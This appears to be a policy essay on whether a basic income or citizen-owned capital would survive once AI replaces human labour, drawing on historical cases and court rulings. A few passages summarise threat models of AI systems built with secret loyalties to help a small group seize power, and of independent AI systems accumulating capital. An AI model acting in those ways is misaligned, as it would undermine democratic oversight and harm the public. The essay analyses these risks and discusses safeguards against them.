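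Democracies may also have lasted because they did better than dictatorships. Von Knebel cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20 per cent, and notes that democracies have tended to win their wars and make better-informed decisions. AI could reduce these advantages by giving dictators the inventions, soldiers and information for which they used to need a free and educated population. Garfinkel (2021) goes further in *Is democracy a fad?* and considers it more likely than not that dictatorship will again become the normal form of government.

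These arguments concern which kind of state will become more common over a long period. They are less useful for predicting whether a particular electorate will lose its vote, since a rich democracy could survive for generations after losing its economic advantage. Optimists expect habit, party competition and wealth to be enough to sustain it. Critics think these worked only because the government also needed its people. The historical record is not enough to settle which view is right.

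### Whether votes would still decide policy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a country could also keep holding elections that mattered less and less. It distinguishes two ways in which people keep a government working in their interests. One is deliberate action, such as voting. The other is the influence people have because governments cannot function without them. Taxpayers mostly comply without being forced, officials use their judgement when they apply the rules, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second influence matters more than voting, but that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

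AI could weaken voters' influence over government. Governments would depend less on their citizens, and politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. The people responsible for checking those systems might need other AI systems to understand them. Each step could bring benefits, such as less crime, less corruption and better public services, so voters might never have an obvious moment to object.

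In the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, people could live comfortably on a basic income while losing influence over the economy and the state. In the worse version, they could not stop the government from taking the income away.

They also argue that different kinds of power reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of their profits to influence policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies can make them richer. Boix's figures suggest this was already happening in the United States before AI had much effect on jobs. The richest 0.01 per cent of households gave 10 to 15 per cent of all contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s, and 40 per cent in 2012. In the 1980s they gave about as much as the trade unions, but by 2012 they gave four times as much. If AI replaced labour, unions would have few members to raise money from.

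*Gradual Disempowerment* describes incentives but does not measure how quickly elections would lose their influence. Its argument is stronger for complicated policies than for a basic income. Few voters could tell whether an AI system had written a banking law in the public interest, but they would notice if their monthly payment fell from $2,000 to $1,800. A payment that slowly fell behind wages would be easier to miss, as it was for British pensioners in the 1980s.

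AI could also make governments more responsive to voters. Elected governments now rely on thousands of officials who may misunderstand instructions or quietly resist them, whereas AI systems might carry them out exactly. Voters could use their own AI advisers to check a budget or compare parties' promises. The benefit would depend largely on who controlled the advisers, because a company that supplied them to most of the electorate could influence how voters understood the taxes on that company.

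Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a more sudden loss of control in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could let a small group seize power without their help. A head of government could deploy AI systems that were openly loyal to him personally. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that appeared to serve the state. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking.

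People's refusal to cooperate helped defeat martial law in South Korea. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and enough members got inside to vote down the decree within hours. When the Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, it gave some of the credit to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. The attempt failed, but South Korea's wealth and democracy had not prevented it.

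Suppose a president needs 20 commanders to obey an illegal order, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent. If one AI system replaced all 20 commanders and had the same 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that the order is obeyed would be 90 per cent.

But engineers could build that system to refuse illegal orders almost every time, which would make it safer than the 20 commanders. Davidson and colleagues recommend designing AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. Optimists can therefore argue that people need not lose the protection that soldiers and officials now provide, as long as governments deliberately replace it. They disagree with pessimists about whether a government would accept such limits on its own power, and whether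 anyone could verify that the systems worked before a crisis tested them.

### How people displaced by technology vote

Elections would protect a basic income only if recipients voted to protect it. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reviews research which found that workers exposed to automation have tended to move towards right-wing populist parties, many of which do not want larger welfare payments. This has happened even in countries that compensated workers who fell behind. If these workers had voted mainly in their financial interest, we would expect them to have supported parties that promised more redistribution.

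Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, thinks this is partly because a job provides status, company and a sense of purpose as well as money. He surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of the workers valued their jobs mainly for the pay. These workers were the most in favour of redistribution but also the keenest to dismantle existing political institutions. The strongest supporters of a basic income might therefore be among the least willing to defend the institutions that kept it going.

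The other workers cared more about purpose, colleagues or status. When they expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, their pessimism about politics and their belief that the system was rigged rose more steeply. A basic income would replace their wages but might do little to reduce this anger, which a party could appeal to in order to win their votes.

In the example of 100 voters, 41 recipients might support a party for its views on immigration, religion or national pride, and the party could freeze the payment after it won. Owners would not have to persuade those recipients that they should be poorer. Alaska's voters have already elected legislators who cut their dividend while spending more on other things the voters wanted.

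This evidence is limited because most of the people Jacobs surveyed had jobs, and the survey measured attitudes rather than votes. Earlier automation also left most people employed, so workers who lost one job could hope for another and might resent being offered welfare instead. People with no prospect of a wage would have much more at stake in each decision about the payment. They would also be defending an income they already had rather than asking for a new one, and defending an existing income has made older voters politically powerful.

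If recipients did vote this way, every serious party might promise to keep the income, much as parties in rich countries now promise to protect pensions. Elections would then be about other issues. The income would be safe from abolition, but it could still shrink gradually if few people changed their vote in response.

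## Whether owning capital is safer than receiving payments

Each increase in a basic income requires a new political decision, so the payment can lose value even where no politician dares to abolish it. If people instead owned part of the machines that did the work, their income would rise as the machines produced more, without any such decision, and a government that wanted the money back would have to take their property. This is the case for *universal basic capital*, which gives each person income-earning assets instead of a payment.

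### From donations to machines with an off switch

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives ordinary people. The ranking doesn't account for how much money each would provide, so a low-ranked scheme could still pay more than one ranked above it. The table follows their order and also shows who could stop the income and what recipients could do about it.

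| Arrangement | Who could stop the income | What recipients could do |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Donors, by no longer giving | Appeal to the donors |
| UBI | The government, by not funding it | Vote |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The government, by spending the returns on something else | Vote, and press the government to use its power as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | A company, by paying no dividends, or the government, by taxing or seizing the shares | Vote as citizens and as shareholders, sue, and sell if the rules allow it |
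| Universal basic capital with off switches | Anyone able to seize or replace the machines | All of the above, and shut the machines down |

A company can escape a tax by moving abroad, but its shareholders keep their shares wherever it goes. This is an advantage of the last three arrangements over a UBI, and it matters most to people in countries without large AI companies, who could own shares in foreign ones. However, governments can freeze foreigners' assets, as Western governments did in 2022 with about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

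A sovereign wealth fund probably adds less security than its place in the table suggests. Politicians still decide what happens to the returns, and Alaska's dividend shrank while the fund behind it grew. The fund also gives the government income that, like oil revenue, does not depend on its citizens' work. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that there is more than one kind of control. A democratic government that used its shareholder votes aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than they would have as millions of scattered small investors.

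### Whether the state should choose capital for people

A government could also pay people cash and let them buy their own capital. Trammell and Ho point out that recipients could spend a UBI on bonds, on shares with or without votes, or on tangible assets such as a family farm. Recipients who trusted that the payments would continue could choose not to buy any capital.

One objection is that people might save too little or invest badly, because they are used to earning a living and to trusting the state. But even a careful saver would need a long time to replace a UBI with investment income. Suppose a woman receives $12,000 a year, saves a tenth of it and earns 5 per cent a year after inflation. The UBI would have to continue for about 49 years before her assets paid her $12,000 a year.

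Trammell and Ho also suggest that widespread ownership of capital protects people other than the owners, as the American Founders believed widespread gun ownership did. If a few people own nearly all the drones and data centres, a citizen who buys a few shares is hardly any safer. She would be much safer if everyone owned some, but each person can leave the saving to others. This free-rider problem seems a better reason for the state to step in than people's carelessness, because it would exist even if everyone were sensible.

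Their other reason is cost. Small savers often cannot buy into private companies, while a national fund can, and it can cast one large block of votes on their behalf. But this argument supports a collective fund, which leaves politicians between people and their capital.

### What companies and politicians now propose

Sam Altman has favoured several forms of ownership. According to Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, he once proposed that large companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value each year. If the fund never sold any, it would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and about half after 27. Altman later suggested "universal basic compute", a slice of a future AI model's computing power. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research, according to Business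 Insider's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

Altman said in an interview on 30 April 2026 that he had lost some of his faith in UBI (Asia Business Daily, *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*). He now wants "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else" (quoted in Weeks, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*).

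The choice between compute and equities matters because a shareholder owns part of a company, while someone with a slice of GPT-7 would have a claim on a service that OpenAI runs. The company could change the model, the terms or the price of later models. Weeks fears that such private schemes would replace democratic citizenship with dependence on companies.

In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund could invest in AI companies and in firms that use their products, and its returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory" and leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out where the initial money would come from. The proposal is for a sovereign wealth fund rather than universal basic capital, because the fund would own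 the assets and citizens would receive payments from them.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger fund. His bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, paid in stock, on the biggest American AI companies. An independent commission would manage the shares, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Fortune (2026) reported that the government could also block company decisions that might harm Americans. Divided among 340 million people, $7 trillion comes to about $20,600 each. If the fund paid out 5 per cent a year, each person would get about $1,030, roughly what Alaskans received in 2025.

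Altman had privately pitched a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill, according to another Fortune report (2026). In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company (carried by BNN Bloomberg as *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). That stake would be worth about $25 billion, or $74 per American, at the valuation from OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

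In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that AI companies may be offering shares as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it regulates or taxes that company heavily. Citizens who live on the dividends would lose money too, and might vote against such measures. Shared ownership could therefore give companies more leverage over the public, as well as giving the public more leverage over companies.

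The United States already has a small scheme that comes closer to universal basic capital. A 2025 law created Trump accounts, which belong to individual children. The government deposits $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds that track American shares. Families can add up to $5,000 a year. No one can normally withdraw money before the year the child turns 18, when the account comes under rules like those for private retirement savings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favours using shares in AI companies to fund the accounts, according to Fortune (2026).

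If shares returned 7 per cent a year after inflation, the government's $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 in 18 years, which might provide about $135 a year. A child whose parents paid in the maximum would have about $173,000. The accounts would give most children a legal claim to some capital, but they could widen the gap between small and large owners.

### The same income with a different owner

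Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka compare such proposals in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. In their model, once AI can do every essential task, software becomes plentiful and physical capital such as chips and robots becomes the bottleneck. This capital's share of income then approaches 100 per cent. A tax on AI services would eventually raise very little, and only policies that target the physical capital could greatly reduce inequality.

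The paper treats UBI differently depending on where the money comes from. Suppose one person earns 10 and another earns 90. If the government gives each of them 20 without saying who will pay, they have 30 and 110, and the gap is still 80. If it funds the same payments with a tax of 40 on the richer person's capital, they have 30 and 70, and the gap falls to 40.

With an unfunded payment, a government can also promise people more than the economy produces. Suppose people earn 100 in total and the government promises them a further sum equal to a fifth of all income, including the payment itself. The payment must then be 25, a fifth of the new total of 125, but nobody has produced the extra 25. Unless the government spends less on something else, it must borrow or let prices rise, which is roughly what happened in Iran.

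A funded UBI and universal basic capital can produce the same incomes. If machines earn 100 a year, a government could tax their owners at 20 per cent and pay out the 20, or it could give the public 20 per cent of the machines. A 100 per cent tax would spread income as evenly as equal ownership of all the machines, although a few people would still hold the capital.

If the economy grows and the machines earn 500 a year, the public's 20 per cent share earns 100 without a new law, while a UBI still fixed at 20 would be worth only 4 per cent of output. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby against any rule that ties the payment to income from capital, and to hide capital or move it abroad to avoid the tax.

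If politicians do nothing, a fixed UBI falls behind economic growth, much as Britain's basic pension fell behind wages under Thatcher, whereas a share of the capital keeps up. This is probably the best argument for ownership, and it doesn't depend on owners being generous or recipients being able to threaten anyone.

Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their holdings or accumulate other people's, because the scheme would then stop reducing inequality. Governments have given out property both with and without such limits.

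### Russia's vouchers

From October 1992, Russia gave almost every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, issuing about 148 million in all. People could exchange their vouchers for shares in state companies, put them into an investment fund or sell them for cash. Prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, wiping out many families' savings, so many people sold their vouchers immediately, often for very little. Others put theirs into funds that later collapsed or disappeared with the assets.

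By the time the programme ended in mid-1994, the workers and managers of the average privatised company owned about two-thirds of it, largely because the rules let employees buy a majority stake on favourable terms. Few workers gained much control. Managers bought their shares or told them how to vote, and many companies paid no dividends, which gave workers less reason to keep their shares.

Vouchers were not the main source of Russia's greatest fortunes, however. In 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks and pledged its own shares in large oil and metal companies as security. It did not repay the loans, and the bankers acquired the companies cheaply. The public had never owned those shares, so a ban on selling vouchers would not have prevented this.

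Russia's experience is still a warning about the timing of a capital scheme. A government might hand out shares just as millions of workers were losing their jobs and urgently needed money. People value future income least at such times, so anyone with cash to spare could buy the shares cheaply.

### Alaska Native corporations

In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's indigenous peoples by giving them about 44 million acres, or 12 per cent of the state, and $962.5 million. In return it extinguished their claims to the rest. The land and money went to twelve regional corporations and about 200 village corporations, with a thirteenth regional corporation for Alaska Natives living outside the state. Nearly 80,000 people enrolled, and most received 100 shares in a regional corporation.

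The law banned sales of the shares for twenty years. As the end of the ban approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and gain control of ancestral land, and Alaska Native organisations lobbied Congress. Congress amended the law in 1988 so that the ban would continue at each corporation until its shareholders voted to lift it. None of the twelve regional corporations in Alaska has lifted the ban, and the original shareholders and their families still own them half a century after the settlement.

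This is good evidence that a ban on sales can keep ownership widespread, but weaker evidence that it would do so for ordinary shares, because these corporations own land that their shareholders value for reasons other than income. Americans with a few units in an index fund might vote to lift a ban on selling them as soon as they could.

The ban did not stop the corporations from losing much of their original cash in failed businesses during the first two decades. The Bering Straits Native Corporation filed for bankruptcy in 1986. Ordinary investors could have sold their shares when they lost confidence in the managers, but these shareholders had to vote the managers out or wait.

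The settlement also gave shares only to people born by 18 December 1971. Younger Alaska Natives had to inherit shares or receive them as gifts, unless existing shareholders agreed to create new ones and accept a smaller part of the total, as they have at several corporations. A capital scheme has to take assets from somebody each year to include every newborn citizen, whereas a UBI includes them automatically.

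### The allotment of Native American land

The General Allotment Act of 1887 divided many reservations into private plots, often 160 acres for the head of a family. Its supporters said private property would protect Native Americans and turn them into independent farmers. The federal government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell it.

By 1934, when Congress ended the allotment policy, Native American land had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million. About 60 million of the lost acres were land that tribes had to give up or that the government declared surplus and opened to settlers. Owners of individual plots lost another 27 million acres, about two-thirds of all allotted land.

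Owners lost their plots partly because the government removed the trust protection on them. In 1906 Congress let officials end the trust early for anyone they judged competent to manage land. Officials later issued full title to some people who had not asked for it. Full title made the land taxable, and many owners had to sell it or lost it when they could not pay the tax. In 1903 the Supreme Court had already ruled that Congress could dispose of reservation land without the consent that a treaty required.

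Alaska Native shares and allotted land both came with a ban on sales, but with opposite results. A majority of shareholders must agree before an Alaska Native corporation can lift its ban, while a federal official could lift the ban on a Native American farmer's land without asking him. For universal basic capital, who can lift a ban on sales may matter as much as the ban itself. But Congress could also rewrite the Alaskan rule. In 1988 it did so as the shareholders wished, when they had votes, organisations and allies.

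### What people give up when they cannot sell

A ban on sales protects people from selling too early, and from relatives, creditors or employers who press them to sell. It also prevents sensible sales. A woman with $20,000 in shares that pay $800 a year might need $5,000 for an operation, or want to start a business, but she couldn't sell shares to pay for it. She couldn't borrow much against them either, since a lender couldn't seize them if she failed to repay.

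The ban also has to cover future dividends. If she could sell the next thirty years of dividends, she would still own the shares but lose the income. Trammell and Ho note that a government might restrict borrowing against a UBI for the same reason, as American law already does with Social Security.

The People's Policy Project's *Social Wealth Fund for America* proposes a stricter version of this bargain. Every American would own one share in a national fund and receive a yearly dividend, but could not sell the share. The ban on sales would prevent a repeat of Russia's experience. However, owners could do almost nothing with their shares except wait for the dividend, so in practice the arrangement would be much like a UBI.

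Owners who can't sell depend heavily on dividends, and successful companies do not always pay them. Google first sold shares to the public in 2004, and its parent company paid its first dividend in 2024. During those twenty years, shareholders who needed money could sell some of their shares, but owners who could not sell would have received nothing, even as their shares rose in value. A fund could avoid this by selling a small part of its assets each year and paying out the proceeds, but its managers or the government would then have to decide how much to pay.

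### Whether the public's share would keep up

Even owners who never sell can lose their place in the economy. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares them to Europe's landowning aristocrats, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats seemed well placed to keep their power because the new factories and railways needed huge investments, but within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their relative power, in many countries without violence. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes the same comparison.

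Millidge argues that landowners declined because the most valuable capital changed from land to factories, and most of the growth went to new firms in which existing owners had no stake. Landowners could not solve this by charging more rent, because they knew how much wheat a field would yield but not how much a factory on it would earn. Industrialists did know, and they kept most of the extra income. Today's small investors have a similar problem, since an index fund holds established companies and misses most start-ups.

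Small losses of this kind compound. If existing owners kept 99 per cent of their share of the economy in each round of growth, they would have 37 per cent of their original share after a hundred rounds. If they kept only half, which Millidge thinks is closer to historical experience, they would have 3 per cent after five rounds.

Owners may also have little control over their companies. Managers know far more about a business than its shareholders do, and an investor with a tiny stake in every company has little reason to study any of them. Millidge expects this problem to become much worse when AI systems run companies faster than people can follow.

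He is mainly worried that independent AI systems will acquire capital of their own. Readers on the LessWrong forum disputed this. One argued that if engineers learn to make AI systems reliably loyal, people will keep most of the capital. It would be like an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had a share of the industrialists and workers, and that share was devoted to making the aristocrats richer. This is a good answer to the worry about independent AI, but loyal AI doesn't protect a small shareholder from human rivals. The founder of a new robot company could own most of it, and its AI systems would be loyal to her.

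Another reader objected that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich. A third replied that nobles made up about 2 per cent of Europe's population in the eighteenth century, and that hardly anyone now lives on rent from inherited estates. Neither had figures on what happened to a typical aristocratic family, which the comparison requires.

People can lose relative power without becoming poor. Suppose the public owns 20 per cent of all capital, its share halves every decade, and total capital grows tenfold every decade. After thirty years the public owns only 2.5 per cent, but its holdings are worth 125 times their original value. People could live extremely well on that while having very little influence over companies or politics. Millidge expects most people's living standards to rise and their political power to outlast their economic power, so that governments may keep sharing wealth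 with people who no longer take part in the economy. If he is right, payments could be more durable than ownership.

A government could keep the public's share from shrinking by adding stock from new companies every year, as Altman's 2.5 per cent tax would have done. Ownership protects the capital that people already have, but their claim on future companies would depend on the government continuing to collect the tax, just as a UBI depends on the government continuing to make payments.

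### Whether seizing property would frighten other owners

Defenders of ownership can reply, much as Hanson did, that if a government seized ordinary citizens' shares, every other owner would worry about losing their own. Cutting a UBI does not have that effect.

This fear would stop a determined group of owners only if it lost them at least as much as they gained by taking the public's capital. Suppose they hold 80 per cent of the capital and the public holds 20 per cent. Taking the public's share would benefit them unless the fear reduced the value of their own capital by a quarter or more. If the public held only 2 per cent, a fall of just over 2 per cent would cancel the gain. The public's capital, like payments, is therefore safest when there is little of it.

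Governments have taken ordinary people's savings without threatening property in general. In 2008 Argentina's congress moved more than $20 billion from private pension accounts into the state system. In 2010 and 2011 Hungary's government got nearly all of its roughly 3 million savers to give up their private accounts by threatening that those who refused would earn no further state pension. Both governments offered a state pension in return, so savers lost assets they owned and received a promise of future payments. Argentine shares fell sharply when the government announced its plan, but markets were falling worldwide that month, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to fear of further seizures.

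Savers in both democracies could vote. The accounts were easy to single out because they had their own laws and belonged mainly to workers, so a government could take them over without changing the rules for a factory or a rich family's portfolio. Allotted land was also a separate legal category, and the settlers who bought it had no reason to fear for their own farms.

If universal basic capital gives people ordinary shares, a government can't easily take them without alarming other shareholders, but many people will sell. If it gives people special shares that they can't sell, they will probably keep them, but the government can target those shares alone. A compromise would be to give people ordinary shares through a fund that also manages rich investors' money, and to limit only the timing of their withdrawals. A government that took money from the fund would also harm some powerful people.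 Trump accounts hold ordinary index funds, but they are separate accounts under their own law, so they have only part of this protection.

### Capital that its owners can switch off

In the last arrangement in Trammell and Ho's ranking, each citizen would own valuable equipment with a device that let them direct it, shut it down or destroy it. Citizens could withhold their capital much as workers withhold labour in a strike, so a government that stopped respecting their ownership would lose what the equipment produced. This protection would not rely on other owners' fear.

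A milder version would give each citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. These keys would resemble the cryptographic keys in *The benevolence of the butcher*, except that each would control a portion of the machines instead of a share in a collective veto. Companies would have to rent computing power from citizens, who could withhold it if they disliked the government's plans.

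Such a scheme would restore economic bargaining power, whereas shares alone give people a legal claim that somebody else must enforce. But it would bring back the problems of organising a strike. One person who switches off a few chips loses the rent and harms nobody else. If a tenth of all citizens did so together, they might cut the country's computing power by a tenth, but each would be tempted to keep collecting rent while the others protested.

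Trammell and Ho admit that the switches may sound cartoonish and that putting destructive devices in critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. A hacker who stole enough keys could shut down hospitals or power stations. Letting owners pause a machine but not destroy it would reduce the danger, and essential services could run on equipment without switches. But every exemption would give the government more capacity it could use without the public's consent.

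Even well-designed switches would give citizens less power if companies built new machines without them. If citizens controlled all computing power at first, and the total doubled every year through machines without switches, citizens would control about 3 per cent after five years. The government would have to require switches on new machines and inspect data centres to check that they worked, so the public would again depend on the government that the switches were meant to restrain. It would also depend on the police not to arrest people who refused to turn their machines back on.

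## Whether a constitution can guarantee the income

A basic income and a special class of citizens' shares both depend on laws that a later government can repeal. Drago and Laine therefore recommend constitutional duties on governments to meet people's basic needs. Premise 4 of the argument, that nothing else makes a future payer keep paying, would be false if such a duty bound even a government that wanted to stop paying.

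The law can protect an income to different degrees. A legislature creates a *statutory benefit* by passing a law, and can repeal it by a simple majority. A *property right* is harder to remove, because most constitutions forbid the government to take property without compensation or a fair legal process. A *constitutional right* binds the legislature itself. Writing the income into the constitution is a form of *entrenchment*, which means making a rule that an ordinary majority cannot change.

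### Why Social Security is not property

The US Supreme Court (1960) ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* that Americans who have paid into Social Security do not own their benefits. Ephram Nestor had come from Bulgaria in 1913 and began to draw his pension in 1955. The next year the government deported him because he had belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939, and stopped his pension under a law that Congress had passed fifteen years after he left the party.

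A lower court ruled that Nestor had an "accrued property right" to his benefits. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four, according to Oyez, an archive of its cases. Justice Harlan wrote that benefits, unlike a private annuity, depend on a worker's earnings record and not on the tax he paid. He added that property rights would prevent Congress from adjusting the system, and that the original Act had reserved Congress's right to "alter, amend, or repeal any provision".

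The Constitution therefore forbids only cuts that are "patently arbitrary" and have no rational justification. The judges easily found a justification in Nestor's case, reasoning that pensions support spending in the United States and that a deported man would spend his abroad.

Recipients of a basic income would have an even weaker claim to it as property, since they need not have contributed anything. A government that wanted to save money or exclude an unpopular group could probably meet Harlan's test. Alaska's supreme court reached a similar result in *Wielechowski v. State* when it left the dividend to the yearly budget.

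### Germany's right to a minimum income

Courts elsewhere have protected incomes more strongly. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 9 February 2010* concerned Hartz IV, a means-tested benefit that in 2005 paid a single adult €345 a month on top of housing costs. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, does not mention a minimum income, but the court derived a right to one from the articles that protect human dignity and make Germany a social state. This right entitles everyone in need to what is indispensable for physical existence and for "a minimum of participation in social, cultural and political life".

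The judges objected to how the government had calculated the benefit but did not find the amount too low, according to the court's press release. Officials started with what the poorest fifth of single households spent, then made deductions for things like furs and gliders without checking whether these households bought any. They left out education. They also set the rate for younger children at 60 per cent of an adult's without studying what children need. The court told parliament to recalculate by the end of 2010, but did not order higher payments or back pay.

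Parliament finished about two months late. It raised the rate for a single adult by only €5, from €359 to €364 a month, and added help with children's school costs, lunches and activities.

The right has mattered more in later cases. In 2012 the court ruled that benefits for asylum seekers were evidently too low, because parliament had not raised them since 1993 while prices had risen by more than 30 per cent. Asylum seekers could not vote and faced strict limits on working. This is probably the clearest case of a court making a government pay more to people with almost no leverage.

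In 2019 the court also limited the penalties for claimants who broke the rules about looking for work. It allowed job centres to cut the basic benefit by 30 per cent, but not by the 60 or 100 per cent that the law then provided for. It left room for complete cuts when someone refused a suitable job, and parliament brought these back in 2024 for up to two months. The right has therefore limited the erosion of the benefit and the addition of new conditions, but it has not ruled out either.

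### Latvia's repaid pensions

Latvia's parliament cut old-age pensions by 10 per cent from July 2009, and by 70 per cent for pensioners who still had jobs. The economy was shrinking by almost a fifth a year, and the government had borrowed from the International Monetary Fund and the European Commission. The government planned to keep the cuts until the end of 2012.

The Constitutional Court of Latvia's *Judgment in the case No. 2009-43-01* (2009) declared both pension cuts void from the day parliament adopted them. The judges relied on the principle of legitimate expectations, which protects people who have reasonably planned their lives around existing law. They accepted that a state could reduce pensions temporarily in a crisis, but held that it had to treat pensioners in different circumstances differently, and either promise to repay the money or give people time to adjust. Parliament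 had given about two weeks' notice, although a working pensioner needed a month to resign and so avoid the larger cut.

The court also refused to accept the lenders' demands as an excuse. It held that loan conditions "cannot replace the rights established by the Constitution" (quoted in Social Protection and Human Rights, *Protecting pensions against austerity measures in Latvia*).

The judges ordered the government to stop the deductions by 1 March 2010 and repay all the money by 1 July 2015. A working pensioner entitled to 200 lats a month had been receiving 60, so after eight months the government owed her 1,120. The court allowed several years for repayment because paying everyone at once could have endangered the budget that funded the pensions.

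Baltic Reports wrote that Prime Minister Valdis Dombrovskis complained, "We will just go bankrupt if we observe all legal norms", but promised to comply. The IMF then put more pressure on Latvia to reduce early retirement, according to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups. Parliament later raised the pension age in stages from 62 to 65, which shifted the burden of the savings to people who had not yet retired.

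### Portugal's rulings during its bailout

Portugal borrowed €78 billion in 2011 from European lenders and the IMF, which paid in instalments and could withhold the next one. Canotilho, Violante and Lanceiro (2015), in *Austerity measures under judicial scrutiny*, describe twelve Constitutional Court rulings on the budget cuts of those years. The court accepted the 2011 pay cuts of 3.5 to 10 per cent for better-paid public workers. In 2012 the government stopped some or all of the extra Christmas and holiday payments to public workers and pensioners. The court ruled that this put too much of the burden on one part of the population, but let the government keep that year's savings.

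The judges also reasoned that pensioners deserved protection because most could not replace their income or change their plans, whereas a worker could at least try to find a better job or emigrate. Having no other income therefore helped the pensioners in court, even though it weakens people's bargaining position. The same reasoning would apply even more strongly to people living on a basic income in an economy without jobs.

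Treating the pensions as property did not give them the same protection. Two Portuguese pensioners complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the 2012 cut violated their property rights. They had lost 10.8 and 10.7 per cent of their yearly pensions, according to the decision reproduced by the legal database lagen.nu. The court dismissed their complaint in 2013 because the cut was limited and temporary.

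When the government cut the holiday payment again in 2013, the Portuguese court made it pay, which reportedly cost €1.35 billion. Finance minister Vítor Gaspar resigned that July. In his resignation letter, he named the rulings among the things that had undermined his credibility, according to the European University Institute's *Constitutional Change Through Euro Crisis Law* (2019).

The government and its lenders looked for savings elsewhere. The court allowed a longer working week for public employees, steep rises in income tax and a special contribution that took part of larger pensions. It unanimously rejected a permanent cut to former public employees' pensions. After another ruling in May 2014, the government gave up the last loan instalment rather than extend the programme.

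In *Constitutional Adjudication as a Forum for Contesting Austerity*, Violante (2021) considers the litigation a success because it forced politicians to find alternatives that did less harm to people on lower incomes. But the special contribution shows how a government could get around such a ruling. A government barred from cutting a basic income by 10 per cent could try to tax it at 10 per cent instead.

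Portugal's constitution also let the president, the ombudsman or a tenth of the members of parliament bring a case, so pensioners did not have to organise or pay for lawyers. President Cavaco Silva brought nine challenges and won them all, even though he came from the main governing party.

The Latvian and Portuguese governments obeyed costly court rulings, which is real evidence against premise 4. But judges cannot collect taxes or command the police, and these governments still needed workers, taxpayers and officials who expected them to follow the law.

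### What constitutional rights achieve on average

Famous rulings may make constitutional rights look more effective than they are, because cases in which a right made no difference attract less attention. Researchers have therefore compared many countries. *Rights without Resources* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2017) used data on the constitutions of 196 countries to test whether rights to education and health care increased government spending on those services.

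Because poorer countries are more likely to have constitutional rights to education and health care, Chilton and Versteeg compared countries that had each right with similar countries that did not. They matched the countries on income, democracy, the age of the population, earlier spending and how likely each was to adopt the right. In a draft covering slightly fewer countries, they estimated that the right to education added 0.03 per cent of GDP to yearly spending on education, and that the right to health care added 0.02 per cent to spending on health. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

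Each year's spending closely follows the previous year's, so a yearly effect of 0.03 per cent could eventually build up to about half a per cent of GDP. The estimate is too imprecise to show whether this happens.

Chilton and Versteeg's earlier research suggests a reason for the weak results. Rights to form unions and political parties seem to change what governments do, because the organisations that use these rights also defend them. Rights to education and health care belong to individuals, who find it harder to act together. A right to a basic income would have the same weakness unless recipients organised.

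In *Do Social Rights Affect Social Outcomes?*, Bjørnskov and Mchangama (2019) tested whether social outcomes, rather than budgets, changed after a country adopted a right to health, education or social security. Their data covered 160 countries from 1960 to 2010. They found no robust benefits, and in the medium term they found higher inflation and harm to education and civil rights. In a 2013 version, they separately tested the rights that courts could enforce and found that even an enforceable right to social security did not reliably reduce inequality.

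Not all studies agree. Rosevear (2017), in *Realizing Social Rights*, found moderately strong evidence across 195 countries that a right to health increased public spending on health care. But he too found no link between a right to social security and income inequality.

These studies test whether a new right makes governments do more, but recipients of a basic income would mainly need a right that stops governments from making cuts, as one did in Latvia. The studies' averages also include dictatorships and countries where courts never apply the right. A clause that named a payment and a formula would be easier to enforce than a general promise of social security, but these studies provide little evidence of how well it would work.

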